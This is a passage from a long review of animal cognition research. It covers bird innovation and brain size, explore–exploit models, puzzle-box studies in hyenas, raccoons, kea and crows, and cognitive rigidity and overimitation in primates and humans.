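The estimates below come from models that account for how closely the species are related. Scores are numbers of trials, and lower scores are better, so a negative estimate means species with higher innovation rates or larger brains did better. The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals.

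| Test | Technical innovation rate | Absolute brain size | Relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle problems | −0.204 (−0.362 to −0.047) | −0.587 (−1.015 to −0.165) | −0.671 (−1.188 to −0.153) |
| Associative learning | −0.014 (−0.107 to 0.080) | −0.109 (−0.379 to 0.158) | −0.050 (−0.371 to 0.272) |
| Reversal learning | −0.050 (−0.180 to 0.079) | −0.277 (−0.619 to 0.067) | −0.224 (−0.658 to 0.205) |
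| Self-control | 0.034 (−0.108 to 0.177) | 0.273 (−0.101 to 0.658) | −0.010 (−0.491 to 0.477) |

Only the obstacle problems show any clear links. Both the scores and the innovation rates are on logarithmic scales, so the coefficient of −0.204 means that a species with twice as many technical innovations as expected needed roughly 13% fewer trials (interval about 3% to 22%). A brain twice as large as expected for the bird's body size was associated with about 37% fewer trials (interval 10% to 56%). Food-type innovations had no clear link with the obstacle problems (−0.046, interval −0.224 to 0.132).

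Temperament also mattered, with bolder birds doing better on the obstacle problems and shyer birds doing better at reversal learning and self-control. But the links with technical innovation and brain size remained after Audet and colleagues allowed for shyness, fear of new objects, body condition, diet and how long the birds had gone without food.

Only the two learning tests were correlated across species, and species that did well on the obstacle problems did not reliably do well on any other test. This fits Audet and Lefebvre's earlier argument that "flexibility" covers several unrelated abilities. Audet and colleagues suspect that the obstacle problems and the field reports both depend on a readiness to try many different actions.

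With only 15 species, the evidence that reversal learning has *no* link with brain size is weak. The interval for reversal learning and absolute brain size includes −0.587, the estimate for the obstacle problems, so the true link could be just as strong. The evidence against a link with technical innovation is a little stronger, since that interval stops just short of −0.204. Lefebvre's review describes earlier, smaller comparisons in which more innovative species made fewer reversal errors, in seven families of birds and in six species of primates. Among 23 primate species, self-control also correlated with brain size and innovation rate, so the pattern in passerines may not hold for mammals.

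A bird that opens an unfamiliar box has innovated in the looser, individual sense, so the link between box-opening and technical innovation largely shows that two measures of innovation agree. This agreement still suggests that the field reports reflect something about the birds as well as the habits of birdwatchers. But if innovation is a sign of general cognitive capability, innovative species should also do well on tests where novelty doesn't help, and Audet and colleagues found no sign of that. Their support for a broader link comes from brain size, which is an indirect measure of capability.

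### Contrary results and disputed measures

Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, found no correlation between innovation and brain size in 144 species that people had introduced to new regions. The correlation was −0.046 for all innovations, −0.085 for new foods and −0.005 for new techniques. The sample is large enough that these results are hard to reconcile with a true correlation above about 0.12. In Overington and colleagues' study, by contrast, brain size explained 13.4% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37.

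The more likely explanation is that Wang and Liu used raw counts. Their "innovation rate" is the total number of reports for each species, and they describe no correction for research effort or for relatedness between species. They also don't say whether they used absolute or relative brain size. Research effort affects the counts so strongly that it could easily hide a modest link with brain size. The comparison was a side check in a paper about something else, and I would give it little weight against studies designed to test the question.

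The study found that species with more recorded innovations were more likely to establish themselves after an introduction. It covered 12,269 introductions of 247 species and allowed for the number of birds released and the match in climate. New techniques had a larger effect than new foods. Raw counts are a problem here too, because a species that has settled in many countries has more people watching it, so some of the reports could be a result of its success.

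Small-brained birds can also innovate when given the chance. Emus, rheas and ostriches are palaeognaths, an old branch of the bird family tree whose members have the smallest brains for their body size. The innovation reports contained one new food for each of these three species and no new techniques. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (Clark, Burdass and colleagues, 2025) tested nine zoo birds with a transparent disk that had five chambers of lettuce behind it. To reach a covered chamber, a bird had to turn the disk until a hole lined up with the food.

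All three emus and one of the two rheas managed it, 52 times in total, and about 90% of their moves took the hole toward a chamber with food in it. The successful rhea, a male, had already got in another way, by twisting out the central bolt within five minutes of his first session so that the whole disk came off. The other rhea never approached the device, and none of the four ostriches moved the disk.

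Clark and colleagues call these innovations simple and attribute them to exploration and trial and error. The disk took little effort to turn, and no crow or parrot has tried the same device, so the experiment can't show how palaeognaths compare with larger-brained birds. The differences between the three species are also hard to interpret. The emus ate every piece of lettuce they could reach without turning the disk, while the ostriches ate fewer than half, so the ostriches may have been less interested. The experiment does show that a species can be capable of new techniques even if nobody has reported one. A low innovation rate is therefore weak evidence that a species can't innovate, especially if few people watch it for this kind of behavior.

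Researchers who use the reports acknowledge other weaknesses. Reader and colleagues note that observers may record only the most striking innovations. Rawlings and Reader add that it is often hard to decide what is new to a population, and that human activity can skew the counts by giving some animals more new things to exploit. Statistical corrections deal with some of these problems, and Lefebvre lists thirteen biases that researchers can include in their models. The data are also somewhat consistent across regions. Wang and Liu cite an intraclass coefficient of 0.36 for innovation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That is moderate, and much of the remaining variation could still come from differences in who happened to be observing in each region.

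The brain comparisons have a different problem, which is that too many explanations fit. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, point out that every major hypothesis about large primate brains has sound evidence behind it. Part of the reason may be the choice of measure. Lefebvre counts up to 26 brain measures in primate studies. When Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, compared 44 published analyses, cognition and social life were associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet and life history were associated with relative brain size. A researcher could reach a different conclusion about primates by picking another measure. The choice of measure seems to matter less in birds, where Lefebvre reports that the link between brain size and innovation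 is about equally strong whichever part of the brain researchers measure and however they correct for body size.

Reader and colleagues offer two replies to doubts about brain size. First, growing and running a brain takes a lot of energy, so the many correlations between brain size and behavior need some explanation. Second, innovation rates also correlate with performance on laboratory tests, which links innovation to cognition without relying on brain size. Given what Audet and colleagues found, the second reply is stronger for primates than for passerines.

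### Why innovative species can still be predictable

Even a perfect innovation rate would tell us little about how predictable an animal is from day to day, because innovations are rare, at least in the published record. Of the 8,645 bird species in Wang and Liu's source data, 7,397 had no recorded innovation. Ravens, among the most innovative birds, had 35, of which 19 were technical. Those reports come from six decades of journals and from a species that lives across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Observers must have missed many innovations, but on any given day a raven would still nearly always feed in one of its usual ways.

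A species' total also combines reports about different individuals. Thirty-five innovations could come from a few very inventive ravens or from 35 ravens that each did one odd thing. According to Lefebvre, low-ranking primates innovate more often than others, so a species' total may describe some of its members much better than the rest.

Finally, a successful innovation tends to become a habit. A Japanese macaque named Imo began washing sweet potatoes in 1953, and other members of her troop later did the same. Researchers recorded the washing as one innovation, although by then it was an ordinary part of how these monkeys ate. Clark and colleagues' rhea formed a new habit within a few days. He removed the bolt twice, then discovered that he could turn the disk and never removed the bolt again.

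## Exploration: trying many actions before settling on one

An animal facing a new problem usually has to try several actions before one works. Most attempts fail, and some are dangerous, so an animal can explore too much as well as too little.

### Exploring and exploiting

Suppose a bird can feed in two places. Place A has food on 50% of visits and place B on 80%. The bird visits each place once, then always goes wherever its average has been better. There is a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that it finds food at A and nothing at B. Its average for B is then zero, while its average for A always stays above zero, so it never goes back to B. A bird that keeps alternating avoids this problem, but makes half its visits to the worse place.

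An animal can exploit the option that looks best so far or explore another that might turn out better. Researchers call this choice the explore–exploit dilemma. To find the ideal balance, an animal would have to average over every future that might follow each choice. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* points out that no brain could do this, so people and animals have to use shortcuts.

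One shortcut is random exploration, in which the learner sometimes picks a less promising option by chance. A common model of this is the softmax rule, which the model of the grackles' choices used for two options. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* gives the general form:

P(i) = e^(qᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/τ).

Here q is the value the learner assigns to an option. The temperature, τ, is the inverse of the grackles' λ, so a higher temperature makes choices more random. If two options are worth 1 and 0, a learner with a temperature of 1 chooses the better one with probability 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1), or 73%. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 1), or 98%. The first learner tries the worse option about once in four choices, and the second about once in 56.

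The other shortcut is directed exploration, in which the learner favors options it knows little about. In the same model, the value of an option becomes

q = m + βv,

where m is the expected reward, v is the learner's uncertainty about it and β is the weight it gives to uncertainty. Suppose a familiar feeding place has an expected reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and an unfamiliar one has 0.5 and 1.5. If β is 0.5, their values are 1.1 and 1.25, and a learner with a temperature of 0.25 picks the unfamiliar place 65% of the time. Without the bonus for uncertainty, it would do so only 12% of the time. If a few visits then reduce the uncertainty to 0.2 and the expected reward stays at 0.5, the figure drops back to 12%.

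Directed exploration therefore fades once the learner knows enough, while random exploration continues for as long as the temperature stays high. Even so, according to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, random exploration can perform almost as well as possible if the amount of randomness is right, and people seem to add randomness when it is more useful. People also use directed exploration. Puzzle-box experiments usually can't distinguish random from directed exploration, because researchers count how many kinds of action an animal tries but don't determine why it tries them.

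### Variety of actions in puzzle-box tests

Benson-Amram and Holekamp (2012), in *Innovative problem solving by wild spotted hyenas*, tested whether animals that try more kinds of action are more likely to solve a problem. They put a steel box containing about two kilograms of raw meat near wild hyenas in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve. The hyenas could see and smell the meat, but to reach it they had to slide a bolt sideways and swing open a door. Each hyena was scored from 0 to 5 for exploration diversity, with one point for each kind of behavior it showed: biting, digging, flipping the box, investigating it, and pushing or pulling it.

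Only nine of the 62 hyenas opened the box, though some had as many as 30 trials. Those nine showed more kinds of behavior in their first trial than the others did. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long each hyena had worked on the box, so having more time to try things doesn't fully explain it. But nine successes are few for an analysis with three predictors, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

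*Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving* (Stanton, Cooley-Ackermann and colleagues, 2024) also found that animals that tried more kinds of actions were more likely to succeed. The researchers gave raccoons in Laramie, Wyoming, a box with 24 small doors, all with the same kind of latch, so that several raccoons could get food on one night. Eight of 35 raccoons learned to open the doors. Each additional kind of action a raccoon tried on its first visit multiplied its odds of success by about 1.9 (95% interval 1.1 to 3.8).

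The link between relative brain size and problem solving in carnivores comes from a similar experiment. Researchers gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species boxes like the hyenas', scaled to each species, and 49 of the animals opened them. The estimate for relative brain size was very imprecise (8.5 on a log-odds scale, with an interval from 1.3 to 16.3). Relative brain size also left a lot unexplained. For example, bears and members of the dog family had similar relative brain sizes on average, but 69% of the bears opened the box, compared with 24% of the dog family.

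In this study, the variety of actions was not clearly linked to success. The table compares the three experiments. Each p value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed.

| Animals | Opened the box | Variety of actions | Time spent working | Delay before approaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 wild hyenas | 9 | Greater in solvers (p = 0.031) | No clear link (p = 0.16) | Shorter in solvers (p = 0.042) |
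| 35 wild raccoons | 8 | Greater in solvers (p = 0.03) | Not in the best model | Not measured |
| 140 zoo carnivores | 49 | No clear link (p = 0.39) | No clear link (p = 0.08) | No clear link (p = 0.57) |

Part of the disagreement may come from when the researchers measured variety. The hyena and raccoon studies used the first trial, before most animals knew what to do. The main zoo analysis used all 495 trials, and an animal that has already learned to slide the bolt has no reason to bite or flip the box. Such trials pair success with low variety, which could hide a real benefit of exploring. When the researchers kept only the first three trials, the estimate for variety rose from 1.7 to 2.8, but the interval was still wide (−1.5 to 7.1), so the zoo results are weak evidence against a benefit.

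Birds show a similar link. Diquelou, Griffin and Sol (2016), in *The role of motor diversity in foraging innovations*, tested seven common urban species in the open and found that the variety of a species' movements was the best predictor of innovative foraging. Australian ravens did best, and with only seven species, one that does unusually well can strongly influence the result. But variety of movement also mattered within a species. When Indian mynas were given a food puzzle with several compartments, it was the best predictor of how many a bird opened.

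It is less clear that this variety is a cognitive ability. A bird whose beak and feet can do more things will try more things, and ordinary trial-and-error learning can then pick out whatever works, so some species may look inventive mainly because of their bodies. The zoo researchers tried to control for this by scoring each animal's dexterity, and the link with relative brain size remained.

### Persistence and fear of novelty

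An animal can persist without varying its actions. One that bites the same bar for ten minutes learns little after the first minute. Persistence and variety are easy to confuse because an animal that keeps working has more chances to try something else.

Benson-Amram and Holekamp call persistence a major attribute of the successful hyenas, although they found only a weak link between the two. Their measure may understate its importance, since they stopped timing a hyena when it opened the box. A hyena that succeeded quickly on its first trial would have counted as less persistent than one that worked for several minutes and gave up. In the zoo study, time spent working predicted success (p = 0.009) once the researchers excluded species with only one or two animals tested. Among the mynas, persistence predicted how soon a bird opened its first compartment, while variety of movement mattered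 most for opening the others. Perhaps persistence helps an animal get its first reward, and variety helps it find further solutions.

An animal must also be willing to approach the box. Neophobia is the avoidance of unfamiliar things, and researchers often measure it by how long an animal hesitates before eating familiar food beside a strange object. In the largest such test, *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) combined results for 1,439 birds of 136 species from laboratories, zoos and the wild. They subtracted each bird's delay without the object from its delay with it.

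Species with broader diets were less neophobic, with the extra delay falling by about 62 seconds (interval 13 to 109) for each additional category of food a species eats, out of seven. The delay was also about 136 seconds shorter in nonmigratory species than in migratory ones (interval 6 to 275). Miller and colleagues suggest that migrants benefit from caution because they pass through places whose dangers they have little time to learn. Birds were fairly consistent when retested about two weeks later, with a repeatability of 0.52 for their delays beside the object. These results show that hesitation depends partly on how a species lives, which could easily distort a comparison of puzzle-box scores. Miller and colleagues did not test brain size or problem solving, so they can't say whether more capable species are bolder.

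Neophobic animals might solve fewer problems because they are less able, or only because they stay away. Rössler, O'Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Seizing opportunities*, compared the neophobia of eleven captive Goffin's cockatoos with their scores on a set of 20 food puzzles. Each bird first had to feed from every box in an empty version of the apparatus, and then from on top of every box in the working version. After this preparation, the researchers found no evidence that less neophobic birds solved more puzzles or were keener to handle them, though with eleven birds they could have missed a moderate effect. The result suggests that fear affects whether an animal engages with a problem more than whether it can solve it. The wild hyenas had no such preparation, which may be why boldness predicted success for them.

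Living conditions also change how an animal reacts to new things. *The role of exploration and exploitation in primate communication* reports that captive orangutans are generally much less wary of new things than wild ones. Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025) report in *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* that the two groups also handle objects differently. *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity* describes evidence that wild orangutans explore more when others do. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* lists two common explanations for the effect of captivity, which are that captive animals have more free time and that they have energy to spare. Such effects can be large. Stanton and colleagues report that 23% of their wild raccoons solved a box, compared with 65% of captive raccoons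 in an earlier study. A curious zoo orangutan and a cautious wild one may differ mainly in what they have learned about strange objects from their surroundings.

### Kea and New Caledonian crows

*Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use* (Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues, 2011) compared two bird species known for solving physical problems. Kea are mountain parrots from New Zealand that don't use tools in the wild, and New Caledonian crows make and use stick tools. The researchers put food in the middle of a transparent box that a bird could open in four ways: by pulling a string, opening a window with a hook, inserting a ball or poking with a stick. Once a bird had mastered one way, the researchers blocked that way.

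The experiment included six kea and four crows. A fifth crow was left out because it would not take food from the apparatus during the preparation. In the first session, the kea found an average of 2.33 solutions and the crows 0.75. Every kea touched all four opening devices in that session, while the crows rarely touched anything but the string. All six kea mastered a second method by the fourth session. Three of the four crows did so, one each in sessions 4, 8 and 12.

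Although the crows use sticks in the wild, they were slow to use them here. Auersperg and colleagues attributed this partly to neophobia and partly to the sticks, which were smoother and thicker than those wild crows choose. Later, the crows often prodded the box with a stick instead of touching it. That is a safe way to investigate a strange object, but it didn't help with the window, which a bird had to pull open. The kea pulled, tore and levered at everything, and one broke the top of the box.

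The final scores were closer than this suggests, since one kea and one crow each mastered all four methods. The successful kea, Kermit, had to work out an awkward way to use the stick, holding one end in place with his foot while he moved his curved beak to the other. The number of solutions found in the first session was a poor guide to what the two species could eventually do. The experiment tested only a few birds, all captive, so we can't conclude much about either species as a whole, but it shows that two very capable kinds of bird can explore in very different ways.

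### How variety changes with skill

The hyenas that learned to open the box became faster over successive trials and used fewer kinds of exploratory behavior. The hyenas that never opened it showed no such change, even though they worked on it for an average of almost four and a half minutes in their first trial. The successful raccoons also became faster, and their behavior became less varied, as they opened more doors.

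The softmax rule shows why this can happen without any change in the animal's tendency to explore. Suppose an animal values five possible actions at zero, so it chooses each 20% of the time. If it learns that one of them is worth 1 and its temperature is 0.25, it will choose that action 93% of the time. An animal that never finds the working action still values all five equally, so its behavior stays as varied as before. This is only an illustration, since the rule doesn't explain why the unsuccessful hyenas were less varied from the start. But it shows that learning can reduce variety, and that an experienced animal may still vary its behavior because it has found nothing that works.

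Young animals often explore more than adults, since they have more to learn. Juvenile hyenas tried more kinds of action than adults, worked longer and approached the box sooner. Yet they were no more likely to open it, possibly because it weighed more than 35 kilograms and took some strength or coordination to handle. Juvenile raccoons also explored more than adults, and a larger share of them solved the box (32% against 15%), although age did not reliably predict success. Among wild great apes, the young have the highest rates of exploration. Using variety as a direct measure of capability would therefore rank the least experienced animals highest. The effect of age on caution varies by species. *Development of cognition in corvids* reports that neophobia rises as young ravens and carrion crows grow up but falls with age in the Hawaiian crow.

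Skilled behavior can also be varied when several methods work. Stanton and colleagues gave the raccoons a second box with six doors for each of four kinds of latch. They scored each visit from 0 to 1 for how evenly a raccoon used the latches and how often it switched between them. Raccoons that had never solved the first box started with a median score of 0.41 and rose to 0.66 after a few visits. Those that had solved it scored 0.77 throughout. So experience reduced the number of useless actions on the first box but was associated with more variety among useful ones on the second. The box's design explains some of this variety, because each door hid its own food and a raccoon had to use every kind of latch to get all of it. The raccoons could still choose the order, and they varied it from visit to visit, though each raccoon's orders were more like one another than like those of other raccoons.

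### Do more capable species explore more?

There is some evidence that primates that use tools explore objects more. *Function and flexibility of object exploration in kea and New Caledonian crows* (Lambert, Schiestl and colleagues, 2017) cites early comparisons of 74 primate species, in which tool-using capuchins and great apes handled objects in more ways, or for longer, than primates that don't use tools. This may partly be a difference in dexterity, since hands that are good at using tools are also good at exploring.

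A more capable animal might instead concentrate its exploration on what it needs to find out. Lambert and colleagues tested this with eight kea and six New Caledonian crows. The birds first had ten minutes or more with a set of objects that looked similar but differed in weight or stiffness. They then used other objects to learn a task that required a heavy or stiff tool, and afterward had the same amount of time with more objects from the original set. A bird that was looking for useful information should have explored longer or differently the second time, for example by lifting blocks instead of pecking at them.

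Neither species adjusted its exploration to the task. The birds may not have seen the connection between the new objects and the task, even though the researchers left the baited apparatus in view. Several birds later chose the right tools more often than chance would predict, but only when they had been able to explore the objects first, so they had learned something from handling them.

Results from primates are mixed. Lambert and colleagues cite a study in which wild capuchins, when choosing stones to crack nuts, tapped or moved the stones if size was an unreliable guide to weight. Young children also explore more when they can't tell what causes something to happen. But when someone secretly changed the balance of familiar blocks so that they no longer stood upright, chimpanzees did not investigate further. Capuchins have smaller brains than chimpanzees, so selective exploration doesn't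 simply increase with brain size, at least in these tests.

The third possibility is that more capable animals stop exploring sooner because they learn faster. In Lea and colleagues' puzzle-box simulations, the fastest learner settled most firmly on a single method. Successful hyenas and raccoons narrowed their behavior, but this doesn't show that more capable species do so earlier. An animal can also explore widely and still be slow to give up a particular action, as the kea were. After Auersperg and colleagues blocked the ball method, five of the six kea kept trying to use the balls, and after three unsuccessful sessions the researchers took the balls away.

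## Rigid behavior in cognitively capable species

The kea that kept trying the balls stuck with a method that had stopped working, as slow birds do in reversal learning. Rigidity can also mean sticking with a method that still works after a better one becomes available. People are prone to this. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins taught people a four-step method for arithmetic puzzles about water jars, then gave them puzzles they could also solve in one step. Thousands of participants kept using the long method. Psychologists use the term cognitive set for cases where a familiar solution keeps someone from adopting a better one.

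### A shortcut that monkeys take and people ignore

Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (*Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, 2019) gave 22 capuchins, 7 rhesus macaques and 60 university students a version of this problem without words or numbers. Participants learned to move a cursor to a striped square, then to a dotted square, and then to a blue triangle, which appeared only after they had chosen both squares. They heard a whoop after a correct sequence, and the monkeys also got a food pellet. After a mistake, they heard a buzz and had to wait two seconds. Twenty capuchins, all seven macaques and 56 students learned the sequence well enough to go on to the test.

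Half of the 192 test trials were the same as before. In the other half, the triangle was visible from the start, and participants could go straight to it for the same reward. All 27 monkeys took this shortcut in more than 5% of the trials that offered it, but only 22 of the 56 students (39%) did. Nineteen monkeys took it at the first opportunity, and every monkey had tried it by the eighth. Among the students who took it, the median first use came at the 43rd opportunity.

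The test was an easier version of one that Pope gave to baboons, chimpanzees and visitors to Zoo Atlanta (*Differences in Cognitive Flexibility Within the Primate Lineage and Across Human Cultures*, 2018). In the original, the squares flashed only briefly, so participants had to remember where the squares had been.

| Version | Participants | Number tested | Median training trials | Took the shortcut in over 5% of trials | Took it at the first opportunity |
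|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baboons | 15 | 14,115 | 100% | 100% |
| Original | Chimpanzees | 10 | 17,960 | 100% | 60% |
| Original | Adult zoo visitors | 53 | 32 | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Easier | Capuchins | 20 | 2,316 | 100% | 70% |
| Easier | Rhesus macaques | 7 | 1,008 | 100% | 71% |
| Easier | Students | 56 | 56 | 39% | 2% |

The chimpanzees were less consistent than the baboons. Only three of the ten took the shortcut in more than 75% of trials, and five sometimes chose the first square and then jumped to the triangle. Among the zoo visitors, children aged seven to ten took the shortcut more than adolescents or adults did. Of all 104 visitors, 50 took it at least once, but only 21 did so in more than 5% of trials. Many people therefore found the shortcut, perhaps by accident, and went back to the long way.

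Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022), in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, tested whether people miss the shortcut because they don't notice the triangle. They tracked students' eyes during the original task. The students looked at the triangle's position more often when the triangle was there, yet only seven of 67 used the shortcut in more than half of the trials. The researchers then showed 34 of the students a video of someone taking the shortcut. Afterward, 24 of the 34 used it most of the time, but the other ten still almost never did, so failing to notice the triangle can't explain their behavior.

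### Were the monkeys really more flexible?

The monkeys had more to gain from the shortcut because they were working for food, while the students got course credit however well they did. The long sequence was also harder for the animals. According to Pope's figures, baboons had a median accuracy of 97% when the shortcut was available and 80% when it wasn't, and chimpanzees had 96% and 77%. The adult zoo visitors had 92% and 94%, so avoiding the shortcut slowed them a little but hardly reduced their accuracy. Switching also had a drawback for people, since Watzek and colleagues' students, unlike the monkeys, made more mistakes with the long sequence just after using the shortcut.

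The monkeys may also have taken the shortcut simply because, as Pope points out, they had learned to associate the triangle strongly with reward. Touching it always brought an immediate reward, while by the end of training touching a square never did. A monkey that chose whatever it most associated with food would take the shortcut without comparing the two methods. The result is therefore good evidence that people are rigid on this task, but much weaker evidence that monkeys are good at weighing alternatives.

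Differences in training are harder to interpret. The animals practiced the long sequence far more, which one might expect to make them more rigid. But they also learned it less well, and a poorly learned rule may be easier to drop.

People's beliefs about what they were supposed to do may also have affected their behavior. The baboons worked at machines attached to their enclosure, with no experimenter present, whereas the people knew they were taking part in a study. One person in a pilot test said of the triangle, "I thought it was a trap". When Pope told American students, "Don't be afraid to try new things," the share who used the shortcut in more than 5% of trials rose from 6% to 50%. Extra practice probably explains little of that rise, because students in Pope-Caldwell and Washburn's control group, who watched a video of the long sequence, used the shortcut no more afterward than before.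 Still, half of the students ignored the shortcut even after the hint.

Rigidity also differs between human societies. Pope gave the original task to the Himba, a seminomadic people of northern Namibia. Before any hint, 35% of Himba living traditionally and 43% of those living in town took the shortcut, and the hint did not raise either figure. More than half of the Himba who started the task never passed the training, compared with 10% of the Americans, so the groups who reached the test may not be comparable. Pope suggests that Western schooling, with its repetition and single correct answers, makes people more rigid.

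Later results from children don't fit that explanation well. In *Social learning leads to inflexible strategy use in children across three societies*, Vieira, Pope-Caldwell and colleagues (2025) gave four games to 157 children. The children were Germans from Leipzig, and BaYaka hunter-gatherers and Bandongo fisher-farmers from the Republic of the Congo. In one game, children learned to pull two pins out of a box and lift its lid to get a ball. The researchers then replaced the lid with an open frame, so that a child could reach in. Older German children switched to the shortcuts more than Congolese children of the same age, although the German children had probably had the most schooling. They may have seen the games as a chance to show how clever they were, and several told the experimenter how attentive they had been in spotting the shortcut.

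So how rigid people are depends on the task and on what they think it requires. Even so, Watzek and colleagues note that no group of people tested by 2019 had used the triangle shortcut as early or as consistently as any of the other primates.

### Chimpanzees that keep an old technique

Chimpanzees took the shortcut on a touchscreen, but they often stick with a familiar technique when the task involves handling objects. In *Skill mastery inhibits adoption of observed alternative solutions among chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Hrubesch, Preuschoft and van Schaik (2008) studied how new techniques spread in two groups. Chimpanzees that had mastered one technique tended not to adopt another they saw. Similarly, Davis and colleagues found in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* that most chimpanzees that knew a laborious way to extract a token kept using it after watching another chimpanzee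 use a quicker one. In a group with no established method, one persistent animal discovered the quick way and another later adopted it, but a comparison based on two animals is only suggestive.

In the same team's puzzle-box experiments, chimpanzees gave up a simple habit easily and a complicated one reluctantly, which suggests that the difficulty of changing a habit depends on the skill involved. In *Behavioral conservatism is linked to complexity of behavior* (2019), Davis and colleagues propose that a complicated routine may leave an animal with too few mental resources to suppress it and do something else.

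Chimpanzees do switch when the new method is easy or brings a much larger reward. In *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, animals that had been dipping a straw into juice learned to suck through it after watching a demonstrator. Both techniques began with putting the straw into the bottle, and the chimpanzees could already suck. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Flexibly Adjust Their Behaviour in Order to Maximize Payoffs*, five of six chimpanzees tried an alternative that brought five times the reward of their usual choice, and at least three settled on it.

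Some of the apparent rigidity may come from how researchers set up the tests. Pope notes that several teams locked the better method during training, so a chimpanzee that tried it at that stage had good reason to think it didn't work. Others relied on a demonstration, which an animal might not have watched or understood. Animals can also find it hard to see how a puzzle box works. *Hardly habitual* found that chimpanzees and gorillas adjusted their movements flexibly on a task whose mechanism was easy to see. When Russell, Buckley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairly flexible*, repeated that experiment with smaller-brained monkeys, capuchins and a squirrel monkey adjusted theirs too.

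### Useless steps and fixed uses

Children can be more rigid than chimpanzees when they learn from someone else. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward from a puzzle box, using some steps that did nothing. When the box was opaque, which hid what each step did, chimpanzees copied every step about as often as children did, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees tended to leave out the useless steps, while the three- and four-year-olds still copied them.

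Psychologists call this overimitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that researchers have since found it in several cultures but not in bonobos or orangutans. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copy useless actions more faithfully than preschool children do. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a pin 161 times after a demonstration, although the pin did nothing.

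Some children may copy a useless step because they think it does something. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that they copy less when the demonstrator uses different tools for the useless and useful steps. Many experiments used the same tool for both, which may have made the useless step look useful and increased copying.

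Functional fixedness is a related kind of rigidity, in which knowing what an object is normally for makes it harder to use it for something else. In Karl Duncker's classic problem, people have to mount candles on a door, and many don't think of using a small box as a shelf when it already holds something. Apes may have the same difficulty. Daniel Hanus and colleagues put a peanut at the bottom of a tube, and apes could reach it by pouring in water until the peanut floated up. Apes were more likely to solve this with a new water dispenser than with their usual one. Hanus and colleagues suggested that the apes thought of the old dispenser as a place to drink. Alternatively, the new dispenser may just have drawn more attention to the water.

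### Is the rigidity a by-product of capability?

One explanation is that people learn rules quickly and the rules usually work. In Watzek and colleagues' study, training took at least 48 trials and the students' median was 56, so most had worked out the sequence almost at once. The researchers suggest that people put the rule into words, which makes it easy to learn but hard to replace. Once people can follow a rule almost without mistakes, looking for another seems like a waste of time.

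On this explanation, rigidity is a by-product of capability. Watzek and colleagues cite two findings that support this. Chess experts who saw a familiar solution missed a better one, and performed like players three standard deviations lower in skill. On math problems, people with more working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind) were more likely to keep using a complicated rule, perhaps because it strained them less. Under stress, they switched to a simpler method as often as other people did.

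Working memory does not seem to explain the difference between monkeys and people, however. Watzek and colleagues made the task easier to remember, expecting that monkeys would then stick with the long sequence. The monkeys took the shortcut anyway, and people took it more than in earlier studies. How firmly each species learns the rule is a better explanation, but the researchers did not test whether monkeys would become more rigid if they learned it as well as people do.

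Repeating what works can also benefit animals in the wild. Lea and colleagues describe how female European shags that returned more consistently to the same patches of sea hatched their eggs earlier and were in better condition. But not every kind of consistency is useful. Great cormorants whose dives varied less in duration foraged less efficiently.

The effort of relearning could explain much of the chimpanzees' behavior. Those that kept the laborious way of extracting a token halved their extraction time during the experiment, and switching would have meant giving up that skill and starting again as beginners. If so, their rigidity was a by-product of skill, and could even have been sensible in the short run. If Davis and colleagues are right that complicated routines use up limited mental resources, the rigidity was instead a failure of capability. The chimpanzees' response to a fivefold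 reward fits the relearning explanation better, although a large reward might also make an animal concentrate harder.

Conformity is more important in people. In Vieira and colleagues' two problem-solving games, children in all three societies stuck with the long method more often if an adult had shown it to them than if they had found it themselves. The difference remained after a trial that they could solve only with the shortcut, so these children knew the shortcut worked. They may have thought the demonstrated way was the *right* way. The ten students who ignored the shortcut after watching the video may have thought so too, but Pope-Caldwell and Washburn could not distinguish people who thought the shortcut wouldn't work from people who thought they shouldn't use it.

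Copying every step is wasteful with a transparent box, but *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* explains that it lets children pick up customs and rituals whose purpose they can't see. Overimitation is therefore largely a by-product of the ability to learn from other people. When a child copies an unnecessary step because it looks useful, the child is rigid because they misunderstand how the box works. Conformity explains less of the rigidity in chimpanzees, since those offered the fivefold reward cared more about the payoff than about what most of their group did.

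The remaining explanation is habit. If repetition alone made behavior rigid, the baboons should have kept using the old sequence after some 14,000 training trials, but they were the quickest to change. In every species tested, individuals with more training were also no less likely to use the shortcut. Habit may still have had a small effect on the participants who began the old sequence and then jumped to the triangle partway through. That would be a minor failure of control, but it occurred in capuchins, macaques, chimpanzees and people, so it is a poor guide to which species is more capable.

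## Are more capable animals less predictable? Variation between and within individuals

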